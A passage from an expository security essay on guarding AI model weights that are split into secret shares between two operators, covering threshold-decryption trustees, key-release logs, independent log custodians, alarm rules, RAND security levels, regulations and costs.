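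Li and colleagues report that, with 300,000 log entries, decryption takes about 5.5 milliseconds and identifying a malicious decryptor takes 69 milliseconds. The decryption figure is hard to reconcile with their measurements table, where the steps of a single request add up to more than 60 milliseconds. For a share server, either figure is negligible next to a 13-minute load. The log size is realistic because a log that adds an empty entry every minute reaches 300,000 entries in seven months.

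### Trustees who skip the log

Three of the five trustees can decrypt without a log entry if they cooperate, since only their own software makes them check the log. They can copy their key pieces to one computer and decrypt there. If they don't trust each other with the pieces, they can decrypt with MPC instead.

The non-collusion assumption applies to the trustees too. Boneh, Partap and Rotem observe in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing* that enough trustees acting together can sell a decryption key that does not reveal who took part, so the sale is a "risk-free profit".

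Chiang, David and colleagues (2024) propose threshold encryption with self-incriminating proofs. The scheme is designed so that decrypting any ciphertext also produces a proof of the decryption, which at least one of the trustees involved learns even if they decrypt using MPC. That trustee can publish the proof at any time, so a company that sells trustee services would have to worry for years that any accomplice might expose it.

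The scheme builds on individual cryptography. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues) describes the field's central assumption, that some tasks are easy for one machine but infeasible for a group of mutually distrustful machines to divide among themselves. Roughly, if decryption includes such a task, one trustee has to do it on its own machine, and the group cannot hide proof of the decryption from that trustee.

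The threat is weaker if one person controls three trustees, because that person alone learns the proof and has no reason to publish it. Chiang and colleagues identify the same problem when a single party holds the whole key and could destroy the proof. They therefore also define a stronger version, which guarantees that the proof becomes public whenever decryption succeeds.

Until such schemes are in use, the owner has to choose trustees who are unlikely to collude, and should use different trustees for A's key and B's key. If the same five trustees served for both keys, three dishonest ones with a backup from each operator could recover the whole model.

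### Matching releases with restarts

A share server needs its decryption key once per restart, so the owner can check operator A's key releases against the times when operator B's server lost contact with A's. The table covers operator A in June.

| Key released | Requested by | B lost contact with A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June, 02:10 | inference service | 02:04 to 02:24 |
| 9 June, 02:05 | inference service | 01:59 to 02:19 |
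| 11 June, 03:40 | account "backup" | no |
| 16 June, 02:12 | inference service | 02:06 to 02:26 |
| 23 June, 02:08 | inference service | 02:02 to 02:22 |
| 27 June, 14:20 | an engineer's account | 14:12 to 14:35 |
| 30 June, 02:11 | inference service | 02:05 to 02:25 |

There are seven releases and six restarts. The engineer's request on 27 June was unscheduled, but B's record shows that the server was down, and A can explain the fault that caused it. The release on 11 June is unexplained.

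The thief with the backup account's password has had the data key since 03:40 that night, because copying 32 bytes is almost instant. He may already have had the ciphertext from a backup, so the owner should assume that he has A's share. If the owner doesn't compare the records until 1 July, the thief could have been working on B for 20 days before the theft is discovered. An alert for every key release outside a restart would have reached the owner within minutes.

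The next step is to check B's releases. If they all match restarts, the operators should refresh the shares at once, and B's guard should refuse all further requests for the old share's key. The thief then can't use B's old backups unless someone at B kept the key. If B's log also has an unexplained release from the same refresh period, the owner should assume that the thief has the weights.

A missing release is as informative as an extra one. Suppose A's server restarted on 16 June and answered queries half an hour later, but the log records no key release that day. The server could not have loaded its share without the data key, so A must have kept the key or an unencrypted copy of the share.

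The owner can also prevent some releases instead of only detecting them. Ryan notes that his protocol does not decide who may request a decryption, and that a real system needs rules for this. Li and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows decryption only between certain hours. If A's guard had released keys only during a weekly maintenance hour, it would have refused the thief on 11 June, and his request would still be in the log.

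The guard could require the owner's approval for restarts outside that hour. Some owners cannot run a server that takes part in every query, but most could approve an occasional restart. But if A's server crashes at night, it stays offline until the owner answers.

### After a legitimate release

Once A's server has the data key, it decrypts the share into memory, where an administrator of the hypervisor can read it without another key release. An operator can also keep the data key, which decrypts every backup of that month's share and, at 32 bytes, is too small to show up in network monitoring or a storage bill. A careful operator would still request the key at each restart so that the number of releases matches the number of restarts. If the guard decrypted the share itself, as Ryan intended, the operator would have to hide 8 terabytes instead, although an operator with its own data centre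 could do that too.

Refreshing the shares each month does not help if operators A and B both keep their June keys. It also creates a new opportunity to bypass the log if the operators replace their shares themselves, because each one briefly has its new share unencrypted and chooses the new data key. The owner can prevent this by splitting the weights again and sending each operator a newly encrypted share, but this requires transferring 8 terabytes to each.

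The guard could release the key only to software that cannot retain it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a key service that gives decryption keys only to programs named in an access policy. A public transparency log lists the policies and the service's software, so anyone can trace them to their source code. This log records which programs may receive a key, not each use of a key as Ryan's log does.

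The owner of a share needs both a log entry for each release and proof from A's server that it is running a program that neither saves the key nor lets A's staff log in. The operator could then keep the key only by defeating the hardware that protects the program. According to the paper, information can still leak through the size and timing of encrypted data, but this is a smaller concern for a share than for user records, because a share's size is public anyway.

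Logging key releases works best for an owner who has split the weights only for storage. That owner expects no releases, so a single entry in either log is enough reason to act. The shares are never unencrypted in memory, and neither operator has ever received a data key that it could have kept. Even if A and B decide as organisations to pool their shares, each guard must first release a key.

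## What independent custody of the logs would require

Suppose that after a year the owner has collected the logs from both operators, checked every seal and found an explanation for every read. How much this should reassure the owner depends on how likely the logs were to reveal a theft if one had happened.

### What a clean log is worth

In this invented example, the owner puts the chance that someone has copied both shares at 5% before looking at the logs. If someone has, each operator's log has an independent 0.6 chance of exposing the theft of that operator's share. Both logs then miss the thefts with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one log exposes a theft with probability 0.84.

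Of 1,000 owners in this position, 50 would have had their model stolen. Of those 50, 42 would find a record of the theft and 8 would find nothing. The other 950 owners would also find nothing, so 8 of the 958 owners with clean logs would have had their model stolen. A clean log therefore lowers the probability of theft from 5% to about 0.8%.

A thief who knows the system will do better than this, because he will choose the route that the logs cover worst.

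| Situation (invented figures) | Chance of at least one record | Suspicion after a clean log |
|---|---|---|
| Independent logs, 0.6 each | 0.84 | 0.8% |
| One fault silences both logs or neither | 0.60 | 2.1% |
| The thief takes a route with a 0.1 chance of a record at each operator | 0.19 | 4.1% |
| A and B control their own logs and collude | 0 | 5% |

The second row could describe two operators that rely on the same provider's logging system. In the last row the logs would be clean whether or not the operators had pooled their shares, so the owner learns nothing from them. An owner who considers a careless thief and a well-informed one equally likely ends up with a suspicion of 2.5%. If a rival has just released a suspiciously similar model and the owner's starting suspicion is 50%, even the best row leaves a suspicion of 14%.

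The 0.6 is the product of several probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the read reaches a capture point, a 0.95 chance that the entry survives until someone looks, and a 0.7 chance that this person recognises it as a theft. Perfect sealing and storage would raise the second figure to 1, which lowers the suspicion only from 0.8% to 0.7%. Better log review that raises the third figure to 0.95 lowers it to 0.2%. Real figures may differ, but an owner who pays only for sealing could easily be improving the part that needs it least.

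### Who writes the entries

If A writes every log about its own share, its managers can ensure that an access is never recorded. At least one capture point therefore has to belong to someone else. The trustees who hold the decryption key are the best candidates, because they are outside A and nobody can read the encrypted share until they act. A cloud provider that records reads from storage can also serve, as long as B uses a different provider. If an operator owns its building and machines, there is no such provider, and only the trustees can keep an independent log.

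A thief can choose among several routes, so the logs need to cover more than one. Improving A's kernel log so that it records a read with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6 does nothing against a thief who clones the disk through the management server. The logs that leave A should therefore include those of the management server, the backup system, the key service and the system that grants administrators temporary access. The owner should then spend money on the route with the worst coverage.

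The owner can estimate coverage by staging thefts. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for AI companies, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL4 it recommends running software inside the protected system that keeps trying to send data out, and employing a team that looks for ways to smuggle information past the controls. A model owner could hire such a team to read a dummy share by every route it can find, then count the attempts that led to an alarm. If 12 of 20 did, the estimated coverage is 0.6, but with so few attempts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. The estimate also leaves out routes the team did not think of.

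RAND also suggests decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee may use, with an alert if anyone opens it. It notes that many experts consider decoys ineffective. They should work better for shares than for weights, because a share is a list of random numbers and nobody can tell a fake from a real one by examining it. A thief would find out only when he combined it with B's share and got nonsense. But an insider who knows which file the inference service loads would ignore the decoy.

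### Who keeps them

The log custodian is the party that stores a log and is responsible for its integrity. If A keeps its own log, outsiders may be able to detect a rewritten entry, but A can still lose the log or refuse to hand it over.

At SL4, RAND recommends that hardware, rather than software, prevent anyone from editing the monitoring logs. Its example is a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction, leading to a separate and otherwise isolated network. If a diode carried logs from A's server to an outside custodian, A could add entries but never change them, and the custodian could not send anything back into A's server.

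The custodian also has to be independent of both operators and of their cloud providers. If it stores the logs with the provider that A rents from, a thief who has that provider's keys can reach both A's share and the logs that record access to it. The owner should ask who owns the custodian, where it stores its data, which service its staff use to log in, and which contractors it employs.

One custodian should receive both operators' logs, because much of the best evidence comes from comparing them. An odd read at operator A is far more alarming if there is also one at operator B in the same week. A second custodian can receive the same logs in case the first fails or cheats.

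A's server has to send each log entry to the custodian immediately, because a thief with root access can destroy any entries still on it. If the server forwards each entry within seconds, the record that someone opened the share reaches the custodian long before the copying ends. With a nightly upload, a thief who gets in that morning has all day to delete the entries.

The custodian could also rewrite the logs. Outside witnesses would expose this, so the custodian should send them a checkpoint every few minutes.

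Finally, the logs have to be kept for longer than an intruder can stay hidden, and intruders in the BRICKSTORM cases often stayed hidden for more than a year. The custodian should therefore keep the logs for as long as the model is worth stealing. The custodian's contract should be with the owner rather than with A, so that the logs survive if A goes bankrupt or the owner replaces A.

### Who reads them

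The State Department caught the 2023 Exchange intrusion because its staff had written an alert and then investigated it. The custodian needs rules of the same kind, and for a share server they can be short. It should raise an alarm for:

- a key release or a load of the share without a restart;
- any clone or snapshot of the share's disk;
- any login with an emergency account;
- any log that falls silent for more than a few minutes.

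An alert that a log has stopped should reach the owner through a channel that neither operator runs. Otherwise the fault or thief that stopped the log might also stop the alert.

An alarm has to be followed by an inquiry, because the log shows that the account "backup" opened the share but not who was using the account. Only operator A can find that out, so the contract should let the custodian, or an auditor the owner names, enter the server room at short notice, copy the server's disk for examination, see the storage bills and question the administrators. An auditor who examines a copied disk could read the share, so the owner should use a different firm for that job at each operator.

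A might refuse an inspection, and going to court takes months, so the contract needs a penalty that doesn't depend on a court. The trustees could stop releasing A's key as soon as an inspection is overdue, which would take A's server out of service at its next restart. The owner would also re-split the weights, assuming A's share had been compromised. This works only because the trustees answer to the owner and not to A.

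A's contract doesn't bind A's cloud provider or the firm that manages its backups. If the owner later needs records from either company, that company may insist on A's permission or a court order. A can give that permission in writing at the start, when it still wants the owner's business.

A financial auditor who can't get enough evidence may "disclaim" an opinion, which is different from finding the accounts wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on outside assessment of AI companies' safety and security practices, cites the international standard on such modified opinions. The custodian's monthly report to the owner should have the same options, so that nobody mistakes a month without evidence for a clean month.

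### An arrangement for operators A and B

In this arrangement, A and B rent servers from different cloud providers. Five trustees hold the decryption key for A's share, five others hold the key for B's, and three of the five must agree to release either key. Two custodians receive the logs directly, each through its own one-way links, and each runs the alarm rules on its own copy. Five witnesses with no connection to A, B or the custodians cosign both custodians' checkpoints, and the owner accepts only checkpoints with at least four cosignatures.

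| Log | Who writes it | Who stores it | Who reads it | How they check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key releases | The trustees | Both custodians | Owner and custodian | Owner challenges the trustees to sign the log's latest top hash |
| Reads on the share server | The operator's kernel logger | Both custodians | Custodian | Custodian holds the starting key and verifies every tag |
| Reads from storage, snapshots | The cloud provider | Both custodians | Custodian | Custodian verifies the provider's signed digests |
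| Clones and backups | The operator's management and backup systems | Both custodians | Custodian | Custodian compares entries with a monthly list of copies |
| Requests for administrator access | The operator's permission system | Both custodians | Custodian | Custodian compares requests with planned maintenance |
| Restarts | The other operator's server | Both custodians | Owner and custodian | Owner matches restarts with key releases |
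| Visits to the machines | The data centre's owner | The data centre, with monthly copies to the custodian | Custodian, after an alarm | Auditor compares entries with camera footage |

With independent custody, the theft of 11 June would go as follows. At 03:40 the thief uses the backup account's password to request A's key. The trustees record the request in the log before they answer it. The custodian's software finds that B's server is still in contact with A's, which means there has been no restart, and alerts the owner at 03:41. The owner tells B's trustees to refuse all requests and both operators to refresh their shares, so the thief has A's share but nothing to combine it with.

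If he clones the server's disk through the management server instead, the clone contains only ciphertext. The log entry for the clone raises an alarm, and he still has to ask the trustees for the key.

The managers of A and B could also agree to pool their shares. They control the kernel logs, the management servers and the permission systems, but not the trustees or the cloud providers. RAND's levels count a security layer as independent only if its designers expect it to hold after every other layer has failed. RAND asks for two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. By that standard, the owner has at most two independent records of what A does as an institution. If these records raise the chance of exposing each theft from zero to 0.3, again an invented figure, a clean log lowers the 5% suspicion modestly, to about 2.5%. Without the trustees and the providers, it would not lower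 the suspicion at all.

### The custodian as a new target or a colluder

Adding a custodian gives thieves another organisation to attack or bribe, and the added risk depends on what the custodian can do. In the arrangement above, it holds logs but no shares or decryption keys, so someone who broke into it could not read a share. They could still switch off the alarms and learn account names, restart times and both operators' weak points, which would help them plan a theft.

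Many commercial monitoring products instead install a program with administrator rights on every machine they watch, and the vendor can update that program remotely. If A and B both ran such a program for the same custodian, one stolen password at the custodian could expose both shares. Logging would then recreate the single point of failure that secret sharing was supposed to remove. The one-way link avoids this, and the owner should insist on it even if the custodian says its software is safe.

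A dishonest custodian could still ignore an alarm, or drop an entry on arrival, before any witness has signed a checkpoint that includes it. The main protection is the second custodian, because both would have to cheat in the same way. The owner can also stage a read of the dummy share without warning and see whether the custodian reports it. Staged reads would catch a lazy custodian, and perhaps one that A has bribed to ignore everything. They would probably miss one that ignores a single entry, so the owner should keep reading the key-release log directly.

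### Confidential logs

Operators will object that the logs reveal internal details of their systems. The objection is reasonable, since RAND recommends at SL4 that companies treat important details of their weight security as sensitive. A and B may also be competitors, and neither will want the other to see its maintenance schedule.

The custodian doesn't need most of these details. A can replace each account name with a number before the entry leaves its server and keep the list that matches numbers to names. The custodian then sees, for example, that account 17 opened the share at 03:40. That is enough to raise an alarm, and A has to reveal the name only in the inquiry that follows. The custodian can hold a hash of each name combined with a random number, so that A can't change the list afterwards without being detected.

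A "clean team" could conduct the inquiry itself. Companies planning a merger already use these small groups to review both sides' confidential records, usually under strict limits on what the group may pass on. *Frontier AI Auditing* also cites guidance on them. A clean team could examine both operators' logs and tell the owner only which reads it could not explain.

Employees also have an interest in the logs, which record what administrators do at work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft for companies that want to reach RAND's highest security level, lists as an open question whether companies can monitor staff closely enough in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. Logging account numbers instead of names would help, but probably not enough to satisfy every regulator.

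### Cost

Storing the logs costs little. A year of empty entries takes up about 450 megabytes at auditd's average entry size. Even if A recorded every `read` call at each weekly restart, its log would grow by about 340 gigabytes a year. At 5 cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's log would cost $17 a month.

The expensive part is having someone available to respond to an alarm at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five employees once holidays are included. If each costs $200,000 a year, again an assumption, the service costs $1 million a year. Alarms from share servers should be rare, so one custodian could serve ten owners and charge each $100,000.

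RAND puts a company's security team at two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, for security level SL3, and at about 100 people for SL4. A tenth of one custodian's time is small by comparison, and an owner who can afford to split a frontier model between two operators can probably afford it. The operators' own time may cost more than the custodian's, since someone at operator A has to explain every unplanned restart.

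### Operators under one government

If operators A and B and the custodian are all in one country, its government could order the operators to hand over their shares and forbid the custodian to disclose it. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes access that a company's own leaders approve, and its example is Carnivore, a wiretapping tool that the FBI used with court authorisation around 2000. The companies' logs would not help the owner if the law forbids them to reveal the contents.

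Spreading the parties across countries makes such an order harder to carry out. If no country hosts more than two of the five trustees for a key, no single government can force a release. A custodian abroad can still report that the logs have stopped. Putting A and B in different countries matters most, because a government that can reach both could take the shares from the servers' memory without a new key release.

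Spreading custodians across countries protects less if the governments cooperate, or if a custodian's nationality is misleading. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, from 1970, while it sold deliberately weakened machines to other governments. A custodian in a neutral country should therefore have to show who owns it.

An owner who mainly fears foreign spies might accept two operators under one government in exchange for better vetting. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their own staff well enough against the most capable states, and suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts or new laws. An owner who makes this choice has to include that government in the non-collusion assumption.

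### What companies already do with their logs

Large cloud customers commonly send the audit logs of all their accounts to one separate log-archive account, which only a few security staff can open. This protects the logs from a rogue administrator elsewhere in the company. But if A owns the archive account, A as an institution still controls the logs.

Write-once storage adds more protection. Under the strictest setting of Object Lock, a feature of AWS's S3, not even the account's most powerful user can overwrite or delete a file before its expiry date. The only way to delete the file sooner is to delete the whole AWS account. A could do that as the account's owner, so the custodian should own the account.

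The key ceremony is the nearest thing to independent custody in common use. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, holds one about four times a year to use the master key that protects the domain name system. Volunteers from around the world must attend, because several hold keys to the safe deposit boxes containing the cards that unlock the equipment. Everyone follows a written script, and ICANN publishes the recordings. A ceremony doesn't suit a share that loads every week at two in the morning, but it would suit the first delivery of the shares, because that comes before any log of reads. Witnesses could confirm that the owner had encrypted the share before it arrived and that the logging was already running.

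### What standards and laws require

RAND's levels are the most detailed public guidance on protecting weights, and logs of access to them appear from the lowest level.

| Level | What RAND recommends for logs |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Record which account accessed the weights, or the storage they are in, and when |
| SL2 | Record every sensitive interaction in a system that allows writing but not editing |
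| SL3 | Have people and software review the records, and record each approved copy of the full weights |
| SL4 | Prevent editing in hardware, and raise an alert for anything outside a small set of known behaviour |
| SL5 | No new measure for logs, but nobody may work on the system alone |

None of RAND's security levels calls for an outside party to hold the logs. RAND wrote them for a company that guards its own weights, and at SL4 it says that third parties must never have access to the weights or the protected system around them. Read literally, this rules out both outside operators and a custodian's equipment in the server room. The one-way link meets the restriction on access to the protected system, because the custodian's equipment can stay outside it. As for access to the weights, a single additive share reveals nothing about them, but RAND does not discuss shares.

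RAND has also published a table of 19 controls for model weights, and none of them is an access log. One control is to back up the weights regularly, which makes sense for a company with a single copy but creates extra copies to guard if an operator applies it to a share. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2024 levels for weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems.

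The draft SL5 standard (Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026) supplements a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers ten of the catalogue's families of controls, but not audit and accountability, the family that deals with logs. The draft calls for "tamper-evident logging" once, for the continuous checks of what software the AI processors are running, and requires companies to log the activities of escorted visitors. But it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a fuller version is to build on existing government baselines. The present version therefore gives little indication of what the final standard will require for logs.

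Its approach to certification is more worrying for a model owner, because the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that a site meets the physical requirements. If A followed the draft, an employee of A would certify A's own sites. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification. The draft's "custodians" are also company employees, those with the highest internal clearance.

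Both documents rely heavily on limiting how fast data can leave. At SL4, RAND suggests using hardware to cap a protected system's yearly output at, for example, 5% of the size of the weights. For an 8-terabyte share, that is 400 gigabytes a year, so sending the whole share over the network would take 20 years. A cap works even if every log fails, but it suits only owners who have split the weights for storage. Servers that run a large model together exchange gigabytes for each pass and would reach the yearly limit after a few hundred passes at most. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only when the model is much larger than the data that has to leave. A cap also needs an independent custodian, because an operator that installed a slow cable can replace it with a fast one.

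The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, asks companies to keep a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds their unreleased weights. It also asks for alerts when someone copies the weights to a device the company does not manage. Both measures would be useful for tracking a share of the weights, but the company itself keeps the registry and receives the alerts. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, but lets them choose which records to keep.

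AI laboratories' own commitments focus on preventing theft. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said that two people must authorise access to its weights and that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. An operator could apply both measures to a share, but neither would give the model owner a record to check, because Anthropic is protecting its own model and has no outside owner to convince.

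Outside auditors can review the logs independently, but usually only during a visit. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* includes a check for cloud-specific policies, such as audit logging in the systems that build and run models. Finding such a policy at A shows only that A intends to keep a log. Even an auditor who reads the entries sees only those A has kept. If the two thefts took place in February and April and the auditor arrives in December, it is too late to protect the weights by re-splitting them.

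An owner can get independent custody of the logs by asking its audit firm to receive them continuously instead of visiting once a year. No published standard describes this for shares of model weights, so the owner and the operators would have to write the terms themselves. A draft from ISO/IEC (2025), two international standards bodies, defines how to log events in AI systems so that others can monitor and audit them, and it may eventually supply a common format for the entries. The draft supports the EU's AI Act and is planned for publication in June 2027.
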